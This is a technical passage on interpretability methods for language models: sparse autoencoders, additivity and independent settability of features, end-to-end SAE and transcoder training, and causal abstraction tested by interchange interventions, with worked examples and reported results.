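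*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to train for this. It uses one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and penalizes the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents. The penalty pushes as many of these derivatives as possible towards zero. An earlier method, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), chose new axes for each layer so that features in neighbouring layers would interact sparsely. It isolated the relevant features in two toy models, trained on modular addition and small images respectively. But in two small language models, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than before.

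A variable with sparse dependence can combine its few inputs in any way, so AND satisfies the condition. A neuron that sums a thousand features is additive but not sparse. A derivative shows dependence only at the point where it is evaluated. If $y = rs$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $r$ is $s$, which is zero whenever there is no square, so an analyst who tested only circles would conclude that $y$ does not depend on colour.

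If each later variable reads just one feature, the computation must be additive. Lachapelle and colleagues prove this even when the feature a variable reads changes from input to input, as long as the function is smooth. Smoothness is necessary because the function $\max(a,b)$ reads only the larger of its two inputs but is not additive. Its mixed difference over the input values 0 and 1 is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, whereas an additive function's would be 0. A network can compute $\max(a,b)$ with one ReLU as $a + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$.

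### Independent settability

In the remaining sense, a computation factorizes over features if we can change one feature at a time and predict what happens. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a car, which can move without changing the structure of the street or the buildings around it.

Let $F$ be the downstream computation, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the values of the two features in activation $x$. Write $x_{a \to a'}$ for the activation after we change the first feature to $a'$ and leave the second alone. The analyst also states an algorithm $A$, which predicts the output from the two values. The features are independently settable if

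$$F(x_{a \to a'}) = A(a', b(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x_{b \to b'}) = A(a(x), b')$$

for every activation and every new value. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which copy one part of the activation from another input.

For $2r + 3s$, the algorithm is that sum. For a network that detects red squares, it is "output 1 if the object is red and square". The condition allows both, because the prediction includes any interaction between the features. The analyst must choose $A$ before seeing the results. Otherwise, almost any table of outputs would fit, and the condition would merely require the output to depend only on $a$ and $b$.

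### Conjunctions can be settable without being additive

The difference matters for the network from the earlier example, whose neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot (1,0,1,0) - 1)$. The first two coordinates stand for red and blue, and the last two for square and circle. A blue square is $(0,1,1,0)$, and the neuron returns 0. Changing only the colour to red gives $(1,0,1,0)$, and the neuron returns 1. The same change to a blue circle gives $(1,0,0,1)$, and the neuron returns 0 both before and after. For every other change to a single feature, the output also matches "red and square".

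Colour and shape can be set independently in this network. The neuron reads only two features, and it is additive between groups if colour and shape share a group. But the mixed difference is 1, so the neuron is not additive in colour and shape themselves. A non-additive effect shows that two features interact, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong features. An analyst who discarded colour and shape for that reason would lose a correct and compact account of the computation.

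The composed dictionary, which has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, does better on additivity, but only on normal inputs. On any single object, the neuron's value is 1 times the "red square" latent plus 0 times the other three. If we start from a red circle and switch on the "blue square" latent as well, the activation becomes $(1,1,1,1)$ and the neuron returns $2 - 1 = 1$, although the "red square" latent is off. The additive formula holds on normal inputs because they never have two of these latents on together, and we can't change one latent alone without leaving those inputs.

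If exactly one latent $z_i$ is on at a time, any function of the latents is additive, because we can write it as $\sum_i f_i z_i$, where $f_i$ is the output when latent $i$ is on. The useless SAE that Gao and colleagues describe, with a separate latent for every activation, would therefore pass an additivity test. The test is informative only if several latents are active together and we can switch them on and off in different combinations.

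### Linear maps and rotated features

Additivity also tells us nothing about the choice of features when the downstream map is linear. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$ and we write the activation as $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then

$$f = c + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

whatever the directions $d_i$ are. Ma and colleagues prove that their residual is zero in this case. A near-perfect score may therefore mean that the later layers are close to linear over the range of the test, and not that the features are right.

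A complete language model is not linear, even if its final read is linear. Normalisation alone can create an interaction between features. Suppose the activation is $(0,0,1)$, red adds $(1,0,0)$, square adds $(0,1,0)$, and the network divides the vector by its length before reading the first coordinate. The result is 0.71 for red alone and 0.58 for red and square together, because adding square makes the vector longer and the division then shrinks the first coordinate more. Without red the result is 0, with or without square, so the mixed difference is about −0.13.

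When the map is nonlinear, additivity can distinguish between sets of features, but it may favour odd ones. Take a neuron that computes the product $xy$ of two features. Its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so it is not additive in $x$ and $y$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad xy = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2}.$$

The product is additive in $u$ and $v$. For example, with $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, $u^2/2$ is 4 and $v^2/2$ is 1, and their difference is 3, which equals $xy$. If $x$ is redness and $y$ is squareness, the additive features are "redness plus squareness" and "redness minus squareness", which few people would use to describe an object.

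Settability is a reason to keep the original pair. If red and square are on/off features, $u$ and $v$ can each take three values, but only four of the nine combinations occur. If we start from a blue circle and raise only $u$ to 0.71, we get $x = y = 0.5$, an object that is half red and half square.

Every function made only of squares and products becomes additive under some rotation, though not always this one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers of this kind, which perform nearly as well as standard ones in language modelling. A bilinear layer takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them, so each of its outputs has the form $x^\top Q x$ for a symmetric matrix $Q$. The eigenvectors $v_i$ of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that remove the cross terms:

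$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

So every output of this kind has a set of features that is perfectly additive for it. Some of these features are interpretable. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, two of the strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected the horizontal stroke at the top, at different positions. Pearce and colleagues derive the eigenvectors from the weights alone, an approach related to parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights themselves. But each digit has its own eigenvectors, and a feature decomposition is supposed to serve all outputs at once.

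### Several readouts at once

Two outputs with matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both additive over some shared set of perpendicular axes exactly when the matrices commute, meaning $Q_1 Q_2 = Q_2 Q_1$. If the columns of $P$ are the shared axes, then $Q_1 = P D_1 P^\top$ and $Q_2 = P D_2 P^\top$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ do too. Conversely, *Solving the problem of simultaneous diagonalization of complex symmetric matrices via congruence* (2019) restates the known result that diagonalisable matrices share a basis of eigenvectors if they commute. *Orthogonal tensor decomposition and orbit closures from a linear algebraic perspective* (2019) shows that symmetric matrices with a shared basis of eigenvectors also have a perpendicular one.

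The outputs $xy$ and $x^2 + y^2$ pass this test because in the rotated coordinates they are $(u^2 - v^2)/2$ and $u^2 + v^2$, neither of which has a cross term. The outputs $xy$ and $x^2$ fail it because the rotation that removes the cross term from $xy$ introduces one into $x^2$, which becomes $(u^2 + 2uv + v^2)/2$.

The condition is too strict for SAEs, whose directions need not be perpendicular. For example, the matrices of $x^2 + 4y^2$ and $xy$ don't commute, but both functions are additive in $p = x + 2y$ and $q = x - 2y$, where they equal $(p^2 + q^2)/2$ and $(p^2 - q^2)/8$. *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence* (2026) gives exact conditions for such coordinates to exist when the axes can be at any angle.

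Even if we can choose any pair of linear features, a network with outputs $xy$ and $x^2$ is not additive in them. To remove the cross term from $x^2$, one feature must be a multiple of $x$. The other must then involve $y$, so $xy$ still contains the product of the two features. Yet we can describe this network completely by saying that one output multiplies $x$ and $y$ and the other squares $x$. A layer with thousands of outputs is much more likely to contain such a pair of outputs, so we should expect additivity to fail somewhere in most nonlinear layers, however good the features are.

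### The scale of the output

Whether two effects add up also depends on how we measure the output. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its logit, the score before conversion to a probability, is −3 for "yes". Two features each add 2. The logit is −3 with neither feature, −1 with one and 1 with both, so the effects are exactly additive. The probability is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$, which gives about 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73. The mixed difference is

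$$0.73 - 0.27 - 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.24.$$

An analyst who worked with probabilities would find a sizeable interaction and might call it a soft conjunction, because each feature has little effect alone but the two together have a large one. *Non-significant p-values?* describes the same effect in logistic regression, where a model with no interaction term still has an interaction once we convert its predictions to probabilities.

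The size and even the sign of this interaction depend on where the logit starts:

| Starting logit | Neither | One feature | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The result is different again for log-probability, the quantity in the training loss. In the case that starts at −3, the mixed difference of the log-probabilities is about −0.74. So the same two features reinforce each other in probability, weaken each other in log-probability, and add without interacting in logits.

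*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that nonlinear transformations can remove some interactions, and the example above is one of these. However, no one-to-one rescaling can remove the interaction in a strict AND. If red alone has no effect, it has no effect on any scale, so additivity would require it to have no effect on squares either, but red does change the output for squares. Finding that each feature alone has exactly no effect is therefore much stronger evidence of a conjunction than finding only that the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

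One can reasonably argue for logits as the default. The conversion to probabilities is a fixed step that we know exactly, and Lachapelle and colleagues point out that we can undo a known one-to-one function before testing for additivity. With a full vocabulary, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so comparing two tokens also avoids the problem. But someone who wants to know how often a model will give a harmful answer needs probabilities, and the interaction is real on that scale.

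### When the features are unique

Additivity can hold for many sets of features or for none, so it would help to know when it holds for only one. Researchers in representation learning have proved uniqueness theorems for maps that generate data. In these maps, hidden variables $z$ produce an observation $x = f(z)$, such as an image, and the researchers use an autoencoder to try to recover $z$ from the observations alone.

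Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the true map $f$ is additive between groups, smooth and one-to-one, with a smooth inverse. The variables must vary continuously over a connected region. The learned decoder must also be additive between groups and reconstruct the data exactly. Each group's part of $f$ and of the learned decoder must be one-to-one. Under these assumptions, the learned groups match the true ones, apart from their order and a relabelling of the values inside each group. The variables need not be statistically independent.

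The theorem also requires $f$ to be sufficiently nonlinear. The first and second derivatives of each group's contribution to the observation are vectors with one entry per output, and these vectors must be linearly independent across all groups. A linear $f$ fails because its second derivatives are zero. It should fail, since every basis is additive for a linear map. Linear independence also requires at least two outputs per one-dimensional feature, so recovering two such features takes at least four outputs, and $xy$ is only one.

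Adding more outputs is not always enough. If every output is a weighted sum of $u^2$ and $v^2$, the first and second derivatives in $u$ are parallel, so they are never independent. The map is linear in $u^2$ and $v^2$, so wherever $u$ and $v$ keep their signs, we can treat those squares as the features and replace them with any invertible linear mixture of the two.

Lachapelle and colleagues compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one on images of two balls. Both had very small reconstruction errors, so reconstruction error could not identify the better features. The additive decoder, which restricts how features combine, matched the true variables more closely. It scored 91.5 out of 100 when only the heights of the balls varied, compared with 70.6 for the unrestricted decoder. When the balls also moved sideways, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. The additive decoder could also draw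 both balls in the upper half of the image, a combination missing from its training data.

Brady and colleagues extend the result to features that interact. They assume that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do, and they measure complexity by the order of the derivatives. Two variables have no interaction if they affect different outputs. They have at most first-order interaction if their mixed second derivative is zero, so the function is additive in them. The interaction is at most second-order if every third derivative that involves both variables is zero. Second-order interaction allows products such as $xy$ between concepts, but not $x^2y$.

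For some order $n$, concepts must have at most $n$th-order interaction with each other, and no concept can split into two parts that satisfy the same limit. This must remain true when we change the axes inside a concept, since otherwise a rotation like the one for $xy$ could remove the interaction between the concept's parts. Under further conditions on the independence of the derivatives and the range of the variables, Brady and colleagues prove that a one-to-one model with the same limit on interactions recovers the true concepts for $n$ up to 2. They conjecture that the result extends to larger $n$.

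So uniqueness doesn't require additivity, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep features that interact. Forbidding interactions can also prevent a decoder from reproducing an image correctly. In Brady and colleagues' experiments on images of objects that reflect each other, a decoder that keeps objects almost completely separate scored 95.3 for separation but failed to render the reflections. Their own model, which discourages interactions but still allows them, scored 83.8 and rendered the reflections.

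To apply these theorems to a language model, we would treat the features at one layer as the hidden variables and the later layers as the map that generates the data. The theorems' conditions are then hard to meet. Later layers discard information, so the map is not one-to-one. The output can also be too small for the number of features. If we take the next layer's activation in Gemma 2 2B as the output, it has 2,304 numbers, which is enough for at most 1,152 one-number features under the additive theorem, but the SAE described earlier has 16,384 latents.

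Only about 80 of those latents are active at a time, and 80 features need just 160 outputs, but the theorems don't apply to sparse latents. They assume that the variables can all move a little in any direction, which sparse latents can't do because most of them are exactly zero. On/off features break the same assumption. The theorems also require exact reconstruction, which no practical SAE achieves, and they don't bound how far the features can drift when the error is small. A uniqueness result for SAE latents would need a proof that works with sparse features and imperfect reconstruction.

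## Training features to preserve the model's output

Language models don't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so researchers have mostly used the later layers more directly. They run those layers during SAE training and adjust the SAE to keep the model's output the same. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, which they call end-to-end training, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They wanted the SAE's latents to represent what the network uses, instead of patterns in the activations that have little effect on its predictions.

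### How end-to-end training works

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its output probabilities, $y$.
2. Run it again up to layer $l$, pass the activation $a^{(l)}$ through the SAE, and put the rebuilt activation in its place.
3. Run the remaining layers to get a new set of output probabilities, $\hat{y}$.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two outputs, add a sparsity penalty, and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the total.

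The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Otherwise the model could adapt to the SAE, and the latents would end up describing a different model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert \text{Enc}(a^{(l)}) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\text{Enc}(a^{(l)})$ is the list of latent values and $\phi$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reconstruction error has gone, so the SAE can leave out any direction that the later layers ignore. In the earlier example, where a later layer uses only the second coordinate of $(3, 1)$, an end-to-end SAE with room for one coordinate would keep the 1.

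Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE trained this way could produce the right output by an unusual route through the later layers. They therefore trained a second version that also has to match the original activations at every later layer:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert \text{Enc}(a^{(l)}) \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

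Here $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, and $\beta_l$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the loss still does not directly penalize poor reconstruction of the activation at layer $l$.

### The GPT-2 experiment

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose activations have 768 numbers. Each SAE began with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that increased the model's loss by similar amounts:

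| Training | Active latents (L0) | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A latent counts as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens. For a similar increase in loss, the end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active latents as the standard one. At roughly equal sparsity, a standard SAE with 42.8 active latents raised the loss by 0.228, while an end-to-end SAE with 39.7 raised it by 0.099. Results at layers 2 and 10 were similar.

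End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because it has to run the later layers and send gradients back through them. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since giving the standard SAEs twice as much data, or a dictionary of 76,800 latents, made no noticeable difference.

This is good evidence that standard SAEs use many of their latents to represent things that matter little to the output. It is weaker evidence that end-to-end latents are the right units, since an SAE can also reduce L0 by learning composed latents such as "red square". Composed latents that share a part point in similar directions, so if composition explained the lower L0, the end-to-end latents should be more tightly clustered than the standard SAE's. But the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower in the end-to-end SAE than in the standard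 one, and 0.04 lower in the one with downstream matching. The larger difference is hard to interpret, though, because end-to-end latents can also drift apart in directions that don't affect the output.

### Unstable latents and unusual routes

The purely end-to-end SAEs had two worrying properties. When Braun and colleagues trained them from different random starts, the latents were quite different, whereas standard SAEs and those with downstream matching were fairly consistent. The purely end-to-end SAEs also kept the output close to the original, but the activations at every later layer were much further from their original values than with a standard SAE.

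Braun and colleagues' comparison shows that end-to-end SAEs were less stable than the others, but not that the others were stable by a strict standard. For each latent, they took the closest direction in the other SAE, so several latents could share a match. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents had a close match in another run, but they used a different model and matched latents one to one, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the consistency of the standard SAEs.

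Both problems can have the same cause. Suppose the activation is $(s, 0)$ for some positive $s$. In the next layer, two neurons copy the two coordinates, and the model's output depends only on the larger one. An SAE can reconstruct the activation as $(s, 0)$ or as $(0, s)$. Each reconstruction uses one latent of size $s$ and gives the same output, so the end-to-end loss is the same. The random initialization determines which one a run learns. If it learns $(0, s)$, the signal passes through a neuron that the original model doesn't use for this input.

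Downstream matching gives the two tied reconstructions different losses. When $s = 2$, one reconstruction changes the two neurons' values from $(2, 0)$ in the original run to $(0, 2)$, which adds a squared distance of 8 to the loss, while the other adds nothing. In GPT-2, the version with downstream matching had almost the same errors in later layers as the standard SAE.

The tie also shows why more data can't always fix unstable features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it. One assumption is that every solution with the lowest possible loss has the same features. In the example, two solutions with different features tie for the lowest loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

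Downstream matching made the SAE modestly less sparse, with 36.8 active latents at layer 6 compared with 27.5 without it, and the loss increase was slightly smaller. Later activations also contain patterns that the network never uses, and the new term trains the SAE to preserve them. Braun and colleagues accept that it may bring back less important features. This seems especially likely in a transformer, because much of an error in the residual stream at layer 6 is still there at layer 7. Downstream matching therefore brings back some, but not all, of the ordinary reconstruction loss. Braun and colleagues found a direction with little effect on the output that the standard SAE preserved and the SAE with downstream matching dropped.

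### Training on the measure

Researchers had been using the loss increase to check SAEs trained on a different objective. End-to-end training optimises nearly the same quantity, which invites an objection based on Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Braun and colleagues reply that we should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

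This is a fair defence of the training target, since squared error is also a proxy, and a less relevant one. But a small increase in loss is weaker evidence that an SAE's latents are right if we trained the SAE to keep that increase small, so we need some other evidence.

### Fine-tuning an ordinary SAE

Most of the improvement in loss turned out to be available much more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

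$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}}.$$

Training recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch to keep the two terms the same size. If the squared error is 200 and the divergence is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 400 and both terms are 200, as is their average. The loss therefore stays on its original scale, and the sparsity penalty needs little retuning. The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, because otherwise the second term would be another copy of the squared error.

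This step closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and without it. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time, but did worse at 20. Karvonen's full end-to-end training also kept the ordinary reconstruction error in the loss, while Braun and colleagues' did not. McDougall and colleagues have since used a version with an adjustable balance between the two loss terms to fine-tune a few of the SAEs they released for Google's Gemma 3 models.

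The correction can be very simple. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit from a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, which is close to the smallest possible change to a matrix. Adding small trainable layers after the SAE also helped, but gave little extra once the SAE had been fine-tuned. It seems that ordinary SAEs share an easily fixed error, and that fixing it improves the output without requiring a new set of features.

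Karvonen then ran the SAEs through SAEBench, a set of tests of how well latents work in practical tasks. The full end-to-end SAEs had about the same loss as the others but scored lower on several tests. One of these, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language. RAVEL comes much closer than the loss to measuring whether latents can be set independently, so a lower score is a concern.

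Karvonen offers two less worrying explanations. End-to-end training has to process whole passages, so it can't shuffle activations from different texts together, and Karvonen suspected that this hurt the latents. However, raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference to the scores. Karvonen also suggests that the latents might be faithful to a computation that is more entangled than the tests assume, but we can't check this from the loss.

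In ordinary SAEs, too, the match between features can worsen much more than the model's output. When Ghosh and colleagues cut the training data to 5 million tokens, the share of matched latents fell to 2%, but the model's predictions were only modestly worse.

### Pretraining compute recovered

It is hard to judge whether a loss increase of 0.1 is large, and the fraction of loss recovered makes almost any SAE look good. Gao and colleagues proposed estimating the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the altered model. The pretraining compute recovered is this amount as a share of the original model's compute.

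The measure is stricter because loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly towards the end, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to removing a large share of the training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into parts. They ran the model with all the parts, or with some weakened or removed, and for each run found the point in the model's training at which it had the same loss. The full model's loss was 2.71. For comparison, the third column below gives the fraction of loss recovered, with uniform guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens (a loss of 10.83) as the baseline.

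| Loss | Increase | Fraction of loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 26.9% |
| 2.94 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.01 reduces the compute recovered by almost a fifth. On this model, cutting the increase from 0.23 to 0.13 would more than double the compute recovered, so the improvements from KL fine-tuning are worthwhile.

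Comparisons between models need more care because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, they depend on both models having used their training compute about equally well. The measure also uses only the loss, so it helps us judge how much a replacement has damaged the model's predictions, but not whether the remaining computation works as it did in the original model.

### End-to-end transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this approach more directly by replacing MLP layers with transcoders. They trained transcoders for all four of their model's MLP layers to minimise the KL divergence at the output, then tested them under conditions that differed from training.

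The conditions differ in what each transcoder receives as input. It can receive the residual stream as the original model computes it, or the residual stream with the errors of the earlier transcoders included. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should perform about equally well in all three. The loss increases for transcoders that each replace one layer were:

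| Training condition | Same condition in testing | Different condition in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 (errors included) |
| Errors included | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 (original inputs) |
| One layer replaced | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four replaced) |

Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers, showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose the first MLP outputs 5 but its transcoder outputs 4. The second transcoder can learn to add the missing 1, which makes the final output correct even though neither transcoder matches its layer. If we then restore the first MLP, the second transcoder still adds 1, and the final output is wrong.

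End-to-end training was again unstable between random starts. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared each latent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 for end-to-end transcoders and 0.81 for those trained to reproduce their own layer. They are unsure how much the instability matters, because a network might have many equally good decompositions.

These results come from one small model, and the researchers made the comparison as part of their argument for their own method, which decomposes the weights. That method's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition, although the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they had trained for. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a single SAE, which has no other replacements to compensate for. But it shows that a good match at the output can hide large errors inside the model,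 and that changing the test conditions can reveal them.

### Replacing the whole activation at once

The main limitation of end-to-end training applies even to a single SAE with no errors at all. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activation, $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i$ (plus a fixed bias), where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Now take a second dictionary, with latents $z'_j$ and directions $d'_j$, such that

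$$\sum_j z'_j d'_j = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

on every input. The later layers receive the same vector from both dictionaries, so the outputs, the KL divergence and all the later activations are identical. Downstream matching can't separate the two, and neither can pretraining compute recovered. The sparsity penalty is the only term in the loss that depends on how we divide the activation into parts, and it contains no information about the later layers.

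We can see what this means for colour and shape. As before, a red square is $(1,0,1,0)$, and the coordinates stand for red, blue, square and circle. Suppose one later neuron reads the first coordinate and another reads the third, and the network uses them for separate purposes. An end-to-end SAE can drop blue and circle, which nothing reads. This is a real improvement on a standard SAE, which would have to preserve them. The cheapest descriptions of the four objects are then:

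| Object | Vector the neurons need | Separate latents (total size) | With a composed latent (total size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1,0,0,0) | red (1) | red (1) |
| Blue square | (0,0,1,0) | square (1) | square (1) |
| Red square | (1,0,1,0) | red and square (2) | red square (1.41) |
| Blue circle | (0,0,0,0) | none (0) | none (0) |

Both dictionaries preserve the output perfectly, but the one with the extra "red square" latent has a lower penalty. An SAE with room for three latents will therefore learn that latent, even though no part of the network responds to the combination.

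The loss measures only whether each whole activation gives the right output, even though training varies the parts, with colour and shape changing from one object to the next. A separate entry for every activation would therefore satisfy it. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about weights. For each input, we could invent a set of weights that gives the right answer on that input and use it nowhere else. The result would match the model's output on all the training data, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works.

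They also explain why removing many parts at once is a weak test. Suppose one part raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so we might conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone would change it. Their method therefore requires the output to be preserved when unneeded parts are fully or partially removed in any combination.

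The corresponding test for an SAE is to change one latent while holding the others fixed. If red and square are separate parts of the computation, we should be able to turn a blue square's activation into a red square's by changing only the colour, and predict what the network will do with it.

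## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

To turn a blue square's activation into a red square's, we need a value for "red" that the network itself would use. We also need a prediction to compare the result with. Interchange interventions copy the value from the network's activation on another input. The prediction comes from a simpler algorithm that the analyst writes down in advance. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such an algorithm is a correct simplification of a network.

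### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, with a rule for each one that gives its value from the values of others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

$$S = x + y, \qquad O = S + z.$$

For the input $(1, 2, 3)$, $S$ is 3 and the output $O$ is 6. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we set $S$ to 9, the output becomes 12, although $x$ and $y$ are still 1 and 2.

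A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the calculations in each layer. Suppose a small network does the same task with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 2(x+y), \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad \text{output} = h_1/2 + h_2.$$

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment map. Here the map pairs $h_1$ with $S$ and halves $h_1$ to get the value of $S$.

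Now take the input $(1, 2, 3)$ and set $h_1$ to 18. We can intervene first and translate afterwards: the network outputs $9 + 3 = 12$, which we read as $O = 12$. Or we can translate first and intervene afterwards: $h_1 = 18$ becomes $S = 9$, and the algorithm also gives $O = 12$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes agree for every intervention the map covers. In the notation of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the condition is

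$$\tau(\text{Solve}(N_i)) = \text{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $N_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the interventions. In the standard version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, and the map may ignore some neurons altogether.

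The algorithm can leave out a lot of detail and still meet the condition. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) repeats an example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for every vote, and the simple one has only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Fixing all the votes in one group has the same effect on the result as fixing that group's total, so the simple model doesn't need to record how each person voted.

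### Swapping a running total

In a real network we rarely know which values of $h_1$ are sensible. An interchange intervention is a patch whose result we compare with the algorithm's prediction. The value comes from one input, the source, and goes into the run on another, the base:

1. Run the network on the base, $(1, 2, 3)$. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source, $(4, 5, 6)$, and record $h_1$, which is 18.
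3. Run it on the base again, but replace $h_1$ with 18 and let the later layers continue.
4. Work out what the algorithm gives when $S$ comes from the source and $z$ from the base. This is $9 + 3 = 12$.

The small network gives $18/2 + 3 = 12$, so the prediction is correct. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

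With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If every swap of $S$ and every swap of $z$ matches, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network toward the same condition over all bases and sources.

One match is weak evidence, and the pair above is a poor test. A different network could have $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = y + z$, and an analyst could wrongly believe that $h_2$ holds $S$. Swapping $h_2$ would still give $1 + 11 = 12$, as predicted. The prediction holds because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two raises the total by 6. With $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source, the prediction is still 12, but this network gives 13. Over all one million pairs, the wrong alignment's predictions would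 match the network's output only 6.7% of the time.

Researchers now use swaps like these on much larger models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model could count around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answers, but only the second has an intermediate variable with the value 14.

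Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the plain sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, and these swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. This is good evidence that the model uses plain addition to answer month questions. The swaps also showed that the addition happens at the MLP in layer 18. Swapping the starting month just before this MLP gave the predicted answer almost every time, while swapping it just after was about 80 points less accurate.

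Feucht and colleagues swapped directions in the activation. They found these directions with distributed alignment search, which learns them from the swaps.

### Why this tests independent settability

An interchange intervention tests whether one variable can be set independently of the others by replacing its value with one from another real input. The test fails if the part we move leaves out some of the variable's information or includes information about other variables.

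Suppose the network has $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = y + z$, and the analyst aligns $S$ with $h_1$. The swap transfers only the source's $x$, which is 4, so the output is $4 + 5 = 9$ instead of 12. If one neuron holds the whole sum, $x + y + z$, swapping it also transfers the source's $z$, and the output is 15. Both networks give the wrong output after the swap, even though they add correctly on ordinary inputs.

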